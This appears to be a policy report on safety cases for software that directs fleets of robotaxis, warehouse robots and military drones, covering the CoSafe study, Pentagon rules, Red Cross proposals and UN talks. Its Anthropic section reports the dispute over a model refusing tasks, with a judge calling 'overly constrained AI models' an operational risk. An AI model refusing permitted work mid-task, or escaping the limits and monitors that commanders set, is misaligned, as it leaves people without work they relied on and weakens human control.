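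The software that plans timetables and decides which train goes first does not have to meet that level. It only requests routes, and the interlocking blocks any that conflict, so a bad plan causes delays but not collisions. A fleet operator could divide an orchestrator in the same way, into a large planner that changes often and a small reservation program that rarely changes and has to meet a strict standard.

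The railway comparison has limits. A railway can detect the trains on its track and mostly keeps everyone else off it, whereas no control centre can ensure that a city junction is free of cyclists. Stopping is also usually safe on a railway, so when an interlocking fails, it turns the signals red and the trains wait. Stopping would not have helped on 4 July, when the stopped vehicles were the hazard. The railway precedent therefore applies much better to keeping two vehicles out of the same space than to preventing crowding and blocked routes.

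Automated warehouses resemble railways more closely, because central software can control every vehicle on a closed floor. In July 2021 a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots run along a grid above stacks of crates and lift out customers' groceries. Ocado said that a collision between three robots started the fire, and it had to cancel customers' orders.

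The collision may have happened because the central software gave the robots the same space, or because one of them overshot its stopping point or reported the wrong position. A safety case for the warehouse would have to cover all three possibilities. The software could, for instance, reserve extra room for braking and treat a space as occupied when a position report is late. The safety case would also have to cover what happens after a collision, since a fire can do far more damage than the crash that starts it.

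### Safety checks for a whole junction

The most direct test of the claim that safe cars do not add up to a safe fleet comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*. Their system, CoSafe, puts a computer beside the road. Each automated car within range sends it the car's position, its planned path and a processed picture of its surroundings. The computer combines these with data from its own sensors, predicts the next three seconds and checks for four hazards:

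- **Collision:** a car's predicted path overlaps with that of another road user at the same moment.
- **Stop signal:** a car is about to pass a red light or stop sign without stopping.
- **Deadlock:** stationary cars are waiting for each other in a circle.
- **Stalling:** a car is standing still for no valid reason and is not waiting for anyone.

For each car it flags as unsafe, the computer produces several possible paths, always including simple braking. It scores each one, for example by how far the path departs from the car's intended route, and searches for the best combination in which no two paths conflict. It also stores which car has to give way, so that priority does not keep switching. The flagged cars follow their new paths, and the others keep their own plans.

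Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe in a driving simulator with seven different driving systems. Each of the 46 routes had two to eight automated cars, along with other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. On average, CoSafe reduced safety violations by 88%.

The researchers also ran three of the driving systems with Argus, an earlier safety system that monitors and takes over each car separately. These are the total violations for those three:

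| | No safety system | Argus (each car separately) | CoSafe (whole junction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 296 | 61 | 20 |
| Missed stop signals | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlocks | 14 | 40 | 8 |
| Stalled cars | 20 | 14 | 1 |

Argus, which took a vehicle-first approach, prevented about four-fifths of the collisions but nearly tripled the number of deadlocks, because cars that gave way independently ended up waiting for each other.

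CoSafe's cars needed joint decisions as well as shared information. Wang and colleagues tested whether CoSafe did better only because its computer had more information than any one car. They kept the shared information but let the system choose the best path for each unsafe car separately. With one of the driving systems, collisions rose to 82, compared with 21 without any safety system and 2 with the full version of CoSafe.

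The tests simulated only a junction or a stretch of road, so they did not cover crowding across a city or empty batteries. About one in six of CoSafe's interventions was unnecessary, and it failed to flag about 6% of the violations in advance. When cars were already too close to get past each other, it stopped them all, because it cannot make a car reverse. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports a similar case on a dead-end street in December 2025, when two Waymo cars touched at low speed while turning round and a third could not get past.

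CoSafe worked fairly well over a poor radio link. When the researchers dropped 30% of its messages to the cars, the driving score fell only from 92 to 90, compared with 71 without CoSafe. The score combines progress along the route with penalties for violations. A car that received no message followed its own plan.

The design requires cars to obey the roadside computer, whereas Waymo's cars can reject advice from remote staff. A fault in that computer could send several cars the wrong way at once, so anyone who installed such a system would need a safety case for the computer too.

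### Can a safety case keep up with the software?

The main practical objection is that operators change fleet software too often. A safety case can take months to write, and by then the software it describes may no longer be in use. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, acknowledge that writing and maintaining safety cases by hand is slow, expensive and prone to inconsistencies, especially when a system changes quickly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI products also depend on another company's model, and the product owner cannot control changes to it. An orchestrator that used such a model to interpret orders would have the same problem.

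Dividing the safety case into modules can let an operator change one part of the software without reviewing the whole argument. For example, one module might contain the argument that a small reservation program never gives two vehicles the same space at the same time, whatever the planner requests. The operator could then replace the planner every week without revising that argument.

Another module might contain the argument that crews can recover any stranded car within thirty minutes, assuming that no more than ten cars are stranded at once and that each has at least 20% charge. If a new planner saves money by sending cars out with 10% charge, the argument no longer holds, even though nobody has edited it. The operator therefore has to write down each module's assumptions as measurable limits and check them while the fleet is running.

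A second answer is to update the safety case continuously. Chen and colleagues build on a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the people who write a safety case also record "defeaters", the reasons their argument might be wrong, and must either refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. For example, an argument that remote staff can free a stuck car assumes that the car can contact them, but many people in the area reported losing phone service on the night of 4 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco. Lee and colleagues propose software that would automatically add new test results and operating data to the safety case, and a tool for regulators or accredited outsiders to check each version.

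These answers are promising, but there is little evidence for them. Chen and colleagues apply their method to the development of a self-driving vehicle, and Lee and colleagues' worked example is a government system for assessing tenders. Neither example involves an orchestrator that has gone through years of updates.

Modules also work better for some hazards than for others. A rule against giving two vehicles the same space stays the same when the planner changes. A limit on the number of cars in a district is just as easy to program, but the right number changes when police close a road or a crowd spills into the street. The safety case has to show that the orchestrator receives information about such changes in time.

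Outsiders also need a way to check the operator's claims. Koopman complains that when robotaxi companies say they have fixed a problem, the public mostly has only their word for it. Lurie wants California to require companies to show through testing that their vehicles can handle large events, and to share live operational data with cities. With that data, a city could see how many cars were stuck and how much charge they had left, and compare both with the limits in the safety case.

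## The defence ministries' case: a responsible commander, legal review and staged trials

No city or outside regulator checks a military fleet in this way, so defence ministries rely on their own chain of command. They hold that an orchestrator is safe enough if a commander who understands it decides where and when to use it and answers for the result. Lawyers review the weapons beforehand, and testers try the system in stages, under conditions increasingly close to combat.

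The argument starts from the fact that a robotaxi company can set a fixed rule that its cars must not hit anyone, whereas a commander in war may intend to destroy something. Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that no designer knows in advance, such as how important the target is that day and how many civilians are nearby. The law of war leaves that judgement to people, who must tell fighters from civilians, call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. A court can try a commander but not a computer program, so the commander has a strong reason to learn what the program does before relying on it.

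Legal review happens earlier and is narrower. Government lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether anyone can aim it at a military target at all. A weapon that passes can still kill civilians if someone uses it in the wrong place, and the commander remains responsible for deciding where to use it.

### What waiting costs

Supporters of this view also argue that delay leads to deaths. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think-tank CSIS, cites an American F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026. Rescuing its crew of two involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. Uncrewed aircraft would have put nobody at risk, but they currently need a lot of staff. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small drone occupies three to six people, and software that directs many drones at once is proposed as a way to reduce that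 number. CSIS adds that caution "is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement.

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has written this reasoning into policy for one kind of equipment, counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the department told commanders in a memo of 28 September 2026 to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.

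Whether deploying early saves lives depends on how likely the system is to have a serious fault. Suppose an orchestrator would save two soldiers a month by taking over dangerous supply runs, and three more months of testing would reveal any fault that could cause an accident with 40 deaths. Six soldiers would die during the wait. If the chance of such an accident without the tests is 10%, testing would prevent four deaths on average, fewer than the six, and the army should start now. If the chance is 20%, testing would prevent eight, and the army should wait. But nobody knows the probability before doing the tests. The possible death toll also grows with the fleet, because one fault in an orchestrator can affect every vehicle it directs.

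### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator programme

The Pentagon is trying to obtain such software mainly through a contest. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a body set up to speed the military's use of drones, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an orchestrator that can direct vehicles of any make. Companies had until 25 January to enter. The orchestrator should let a commander state the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, by voice, text or touch, instead of clicking through menus.

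The organisers divided the contest into "sprints" of increasing difficulty. Companies could join only before the first sprint, and any company that fails to complete a sprint drops out. Those that perform well can move straight to contracts for large-scale use.

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a six-month plan with five phases, from software development to real-world tests. The later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them. SpaceX and xAI are working together on the whole project, while OpenAI limits its part to functions such as voice control. Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and not control how the drones behave. *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* (Richman, 2026)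 reports that Google was among the companies chosen to advance but pulled out after an internal audit.

On 19 November 2026, ten months into the contest, the department announced that it had advanced the programme. It named no winner and released no scores. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the department will publish results when the contest is complete.

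The department's evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could integrate a range of uncrewed systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Both qualities are useful, but neither shows how often the software sends a vehicle to the wrong place. A sprint can still expose such errors, because a company whose software keeps making them may fail to complete it. The department has not published a pass mark, so it is unclear how much protection this gives.

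Staged elimination fits the ministries' view of safety because early failures involve few vehicles and operators get to know the software before it reaches combat. But a lighter workload can weaken the understanding a responsible commander needs, since someone with less to do may notice less. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest opened, said that the human must always understand clearly what the system is doing and why. Researchers who study pilots pause a simulation without warning and ask what is happening around the aircraft. Evaluators could use the same method to test whether an operator knows where each drone is going and why.

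### A new command for autonomous warfare

The organisation that would use the winning software does not exist yet. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with powers resembling those of a military service (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Owen West, on leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who also manages the department's uncrewed-systems programmes.

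Their memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send the president its choice of commander and sets a deadline of 1 October for the command to reach initial operational capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create a command without a new law, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the Senate must confirm its four-star commander and that the promised budget and purchasing powers may require legislation. Support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser write that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

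A single command could make it clearer who is responsible for an orchestrator, but at present that responsibility keeps moving. In October a new task force within US Special Operations Command absorbed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. Reorganisation can disperse the people who know why a system has a particular limit, just as others prepare to use it on a larger scale. The absorbed group had a budget of $225 million when it began in late 2025, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion.

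Project Agincourt also aims to let commanders in different regions choose their own mix of machines. This makes military sense because boats matter more in the Pacific than on the plains of eastern Europe. For testing, this means an orchestrator that worked well with one region's fleet may meet unfamiliar vehicles, distances and radio conditions in another.

### Which weapons get a senior review

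The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

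It does distinguish two kinds of weapon by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but "tanks of this model" is not. Applied to orders that someone might give an orchestrator, the definitions work out like this:

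| Order | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| "Take these supplies to the eastern outpost" (unarmed trucks) | Outside the directive | No |
| "Sink the three boats leaving that harbour" | Semi-autonomous, because the operator chose the group | No |
| "Shoot down any drone attacking this staffed base" (an operator watches and can stop it) | Supervised local defence against equipment | No |
| "Sink any missile boat that enters this area tonight" | Autonomous, because the software picks the boats | Yes |

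In the second case the orchestrator may still decide, without senior review, which drone attacks which boat, in what order and when. But the exemption covers only systems with no autonomous mode, so the same armed fleet needs the review if it can also accept the fourth order. Two further exemptions cover supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend autonomous vehicles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

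Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each of two stages, before formal development and before it enters service. Both panels include the policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The first review covers the design and the plans for testing. Attacks must stay within the time and area that the commander intended, and a system that cannot do this must break off or ask an operator. Before the weapon enters service, the officials also check that the tests were realistic, that operators understand the system's limits, that a legal review is complete and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review. Congress added a section on the notification of such waivers to the defence act for fiscal year 2026 (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization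 Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

The exempt weapons must still go through verification, which checks that hardware and software meet their specifications, and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises from interactions between parts. This requirement comes closest to addressing the fleet-level hazards of crowding and deadlock. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The department accepts some risk, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still completing the mission.

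The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. A host country might then withdraw permission for American bases or flights. Manipulation is a serious danger for an orchestrator because an enemy who feeds it false positions could misdirect many vehicles without breaking into any of them.

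### Grading a "reassign vehicle" command

Directive 3000.09 requires system safety work under MIL-STD-882E, a military standard for identifying hazards and deciding who may accept the remaining risk. The standard sorts accidents by severity, as catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible, and by probability, from frequent to improbable. A catastrophic accident causes a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is a high risk if engineers expect it occasionally, a serious risk if its probability is remote, and a medium risk if it is improbable.

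Software needs a different method, because past data rarely show how likely a given software function is to fail. The standard therefore combines the severity of the worst result with the amount of control the software has. The combination gives a criticality index, on which 1 demands the most thorough work:

| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
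| Autonomous: nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: another controller must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs an operator's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Index 1 requires engineers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety tests. Software with no effect on safety falls under index 5, which requires neither analysis nor safety tests.

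For example, an orchestrator function called "reassign vehicle" might switch an uncrewed truck from one delivery to another, with a new route that crosses a camp where soldiers are asleep on the ground. The truck's sensors may miss a person lying in the dark, so the worst result is a death. If the truck acts on the order at once and nothing else can stop it in time, the function belongs in the top left cell, at index 1.

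Adding an independent monitor to stop the truck at the edge of the camp would make the function semi-autonomous, but the index would stay at 1. Where someone could die, the standard requires the same depth of analysis with the monitor as without it, so making the vehicles safe does not remove the need to examine the orchestrator. The index could be 2 if a supervisor had to confirm each reassignment and there were independent backups for every hazard. If the orchestrator only suggests a reassignment and the operator does not have to act on it to prevent an accident, the index is 3.

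The grade depends on how people will use the function in practice. A supervisor who has two seconds to confirm an order and no map of the camp formally completes the command but provides little check on it. The severity also depends on the mission. Reassigning a camera drone looks harmless unless a patrol is relying on it to warn of an ambush. Because the Pentagon wants one orchestrator for many vehicles and missions, the developers would have to grade the function by its worst plausible use.

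Learned software is also hard to analyse. Engineers can tell what a sorting program will do from its code, but a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Engineers could keep the learned part away from index 1 by dividing the orchestrator as railways do, so that the learned part only proposes reassignments and a small conventional program checks them.

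If the developers leave out the work that index 1 requires, the programme has to record a high risk, and a senior acquisition official has to accept that risk. The standard thus reflects the ministries' general approach of allowing a dangerous gap to remain if a person with enough authority knows about it and signs for it.

### Britain asks for an argument

British rules put more weight on the safety case. Def Stan 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management, and JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, both call for a safety case. JSP 936 applies to AI across defence, including AI that does not control a weapon.

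For "reassign vehicle", a British contractor would have to explain why the analyses and tests show that the risk is acceptable. The contractor might argue that the orchestrator never sends a truck into an area occupied by troops, because it holds a current map of those areas and rejects any route that enters one. Making this argument exposes its weak point, which is how the map stays current when troops move and radios fail. An engineer working through a list of prescribed tasks could overlook this problem, although a good hazard analysis under the American standard should find it too.

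Safety cases can also create false confidence. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. People could make the same assumption about an orchestrator after years of uneventful exercises.

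Britain will need such arguments if it carries out its plans for lethal drone swarms. According to RUSI's commentary on those plans, swarming with current technology mostly means one operator directing several drones through software. Much of the safety case would therefore concern the software and what the operator can see of it.

### Evidence about the orchestrator itself

These instruments were mostly written for vehicles and munitions. CSIS argues that people still apply Directive 3000.09 to the drone or the munition, although the software directing them may assign targets and determine when to strike. It wants the Pentagon to treat any software that can select and engage targets as an autonomous weapon system in its own right.

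The directive's current text could cover an orchestrator, because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons together with the related equipment they need to operate, and an orchestrator could count as such equipment. Even then, the evidence would concern a particular combination of software and weapons. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it sets no requirements for an orchestrator that sends supply trucks through a camp, even though the trucks could kill people.

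MIL-STD-882E covers individual software functions, whether or not they involve weapons. It also describes a hazard analysis for a "system of systems", which would suit a fleet well, but the analysis is optional unless the contract requires it. Under Def Stan 00-56, the scope of the safety case also depends largely on the contract. If the ministry buys an orchestrator separately, the contractor must make a safety case for it. If the ministry buys the software bundled with twenty drones, one safety case may cover the whole bundle, and the ministry might later connect other drones to the same software.

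Another American rule, a Pentagon instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", applies to software regardless of what it directs. In force since 8 September 2026, it requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams that use AI must also record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These reviews and records provide evidence about how people built the orchestrator itself, but not about what a fleet does under its direction.

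None of the American instruments always requires proof that an orchestrator is safe independently of the vehicles it directs. This matters because the Pentagon wants software that works with any vehicle. Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, according to CSIS. With 400 types, there are 79,800 possible pairs. No army can test every pair, so armies need evidence about what the orchestrator assumes of any vehicle that joins, such as how fast the vehicle reports its position and what it does when told to stop. A fixed-wing drone told to stop, for example, may need its own reserved airspace in which to circle.

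Officials would answer that a fleet's performance in the field is better evidence than documents. In a letter of 19 October, West and Strasiser wrote that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems spread. Trials can reveal faults that no analyst imagined. But combat favours systems that hit the enemy, and an orchestrator can do that well for months before a rare combination of events puts two units' drones in the same airspace.

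The Pentagon could also point to its reviews. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson said that Directive 3000.09 ensures that the department develops and fields autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully. The spokesperson would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The military has obvious reasons for secrecy, but outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have ever examined an orchestrator separately.

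In a June memorandum, the White House ordered standard methods for testing AI across national security and gave officials 120 days to submit them for review. These methods could lead to more testing, and could cover an orchestrator as an AI system even when it directs no weapons. The memorandum also requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Its sentence on commanders' accountability concerns free speech, privacy and civil liberties, and leaves the use of force to the directive.

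The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would go further by writing the directive's review process into law and setting criteria for testing (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Systems would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses would be especially useful for judging orchestrators, since two drones almost colliding may reveal a planning fault before anyone gets hurt. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Under the Senate bill, the Pentagon's operational test office would check that weapons work as expected, but the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

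## The case for decisions that no orchestrator may be given

Holding a commander responsible is a weak safeguard if the commander cannot know what the software will attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that initiated the Geneva Conventions, therefore wants states to bar software from making some decisions, above all the decision to use force against a person. Supporters of this view hold that software should not make these decisions even if it performs well in tests.

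Like Directive 3000.09, the ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and strikes targets by itself once active. The weapon does this by matching what its sensors detect to a stored "target profile", such as the shape, heat and speed of a type of military vehicle. This definition includes landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons, but excludes drones that only navigate by themselves. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene.

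### The Red Cross argument and its proposed rules

The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target or time of a strike, so activation is the last point at which the user can be sure of making the judgement that the law of war requires. The ICRC concludes that, at activation, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. A commander might be able to judge this for an empty patch of sea over one hour, but is unlikely to be able to for a city over a week.

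The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two groups of weapons outright. One is weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, because using them amounts to firing blind. The ICRC suspects that this group includes weapons that keep learning after activation and some swarms, whose drones may react to one another in ways nobody planned.

The other ban would cover weapons that target people. A soldier can change from a lawful target into a protected person within seconds, by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. Someone laying down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor data as someone about to fire it. Even states disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk.

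All other autonomous weapons would have to stay within limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry families in the afternoon.
- **Time and area:** a bounded period and a bounded place.
- **Scale:** a cap on matters such as the number of strikes. The treaty on cluster munitions already exempts some weapons only if they contain fewer than ten submunitions.
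- **Situation:** only places where no civilians are present.
- **Control:** a person who can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible. Otherwise the weapon must destroy or disable itself.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

If software learned to recognise surrender better than soldiers do, the point about the rifle would lose much of its force, but the ethical objection would not. RCRC Conference (2022), a report from the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, says such weapons would replace human decisions about life and death with "sensors, software and machine processes". On this view, it is wrong to kill someone when no human has decided that this particular person should die, even if the machine picked a lawful target. People who do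 not share that conviction have to rely on the legal argument, which better technology could weaken.

### One order, six decisions

An orchestrator makes the commander's task harder because one approval can set many vehicles in motion. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation. One order to a fleet can therefore start dozens of attacks, and the commander must answer for the legality of each.

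Suppose that at 18:00 a commander gives ten armed drones the order "destroy enemy tanks that try to cross this stretch of river before 06:00". A picture taken half an hour earlier shows tanks near two bridges and no civilians. During the night the orchestrator makes six decisions:

| Time and place | Decision | Did the approval cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 18:10, launch site | Send six drones to the north bridge and four to the south bridge | Yes. The commander expected the software to divide the fleet |
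| 18:40, north bridge | Strike a tank driving onto the bridge | Yes. It fits the order, and the picture is still recent |
| 21:15, south bridge | Strike a fuel lorry that the software counts as part of the tank force | No. The order named tanks, and the lorry may be civilian |
| 23:50, north bridge | Strike a halted tank whose crew are climbing out with their hands up | No. The crew appear to be surrendering, which nobody could judge at 18:00 |
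| 02:30, a ford between the bridges | Strike a tank that is crossing among families fleeing a village | Only in its wording. Nobody has weighed the danger to the families |
| 05:20, two kilometres beyond the river | Strike a tank that has turned back | No. The tank is outside the area and no longer trying to cross |

The strikes on the lorry and the retreating tank break the order. Testing could expose such faults, and a monitor on each drone could use a list of permitted targets and a map to block both strikes. The strike on the tank at the ford is different because the software does exactly what the commander asked. That strike would pass a test of whether the drones follow orders.

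The Red Cross ban on targeting people would not protect the surrendering crew, because the drone's target profile describes a tank. Its rule against use near civilians would protect the families only if someone noticed they had arrived. A short time limit would help more, because if the order had expired at 19:00, the commander would have needed a new picture before approving anything else.

A commander could authorise force in limited steps, starting with one bridge for one hour, just as a fleet control system releases a warehouse robot's route one stretch at a time. The military drawback is that if the enemy jams the radio, the drones have to hold their fire when the hour ends, and the tanks may cross the bridge.

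The risk of at least one unlawful strike also grows with the number of strikes. If each strike has a probability p of being lawful and errors are independent, the chance that all n strikes are lawful is pⁿ. With p = 0.98, that is 89% for six strikes but only 13% for a hundred. Errors in a fleet are often not independent, because every drone may carry the same target profile. If that profile wrongly matches a certain tractor to a tank, every drone carrying it will make the same error.

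The first decision in the table, which of two bridges to send drones to, helps determine who comes under fire, even though it involves no weapon. The ICRC's definition leaves out software that only navigates or only advises a person, so an orchestrator that moves armed drones, or recommends targets for someone to approve, might not be covered by the proposed rules. A UN draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. That wording could include an orchestrator if it and the drones together identify, select and engage targets.

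### The UN talks

States have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one state can block a decision that all the others support.

A group of government experts finished three years of work in September 2026 with a report on what an agreement might contain. The report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the report. The final text dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.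 These omissions are serious for orchestrators, because commanders need to foresee what a fleet will do and investigators need a record of which software chose which target.

The draft lacked two of the ICRC's central proposals even before those cuts. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August, asked states to add the ban on targeting people and to restore the limit to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

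The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, did not launch negotiations on a rule book. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and the experts may recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

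About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States prefers something closer to guidelines because it considers the existing law of war sufficient. Russia, India and Turkey support that position, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Critics say the leading developers also want to avoid restrictions on what they do.

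The positions of other military powers are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian, reports that China and Iran were open to a new protocol. It counts European states among those willing to consider one, but also lists Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the objectors, as states did with cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would come sooner, but it would probably not bind the countries building the largest fleets.

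### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse to let its software make certain decisions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, let the American military use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

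Anthropic justified the limit on weapons by saying that AI is not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. This objection is narrower than the Red Cross's ethical one, since better models could remove it. The company opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that greater reliability would not remove. Defence officials replied that commanders could not depend on a model that might refuse a lawful task during an operation. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

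In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation of Anthropic, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

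The appeals judges saw no contradiction between the rulings. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary", which implies bad intent, while the law before them covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic openly manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks, though he did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" too far. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the government.

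The Pentagon's worry is a real safety concern for a fleet, because a planner that stops halfway through a mission could leave vehicles stranded under fire. But refusal is not always a fault, because Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to refuse if it cannot stay within the commander's limits. A commander needs to know beforehand when the software will refuse. The September ruling lets the Pentagon reject a supplier that sets its own limits on what the software will do, but it does not settle whether today's models are reliable enough to choose targets.

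### Objections to new rules

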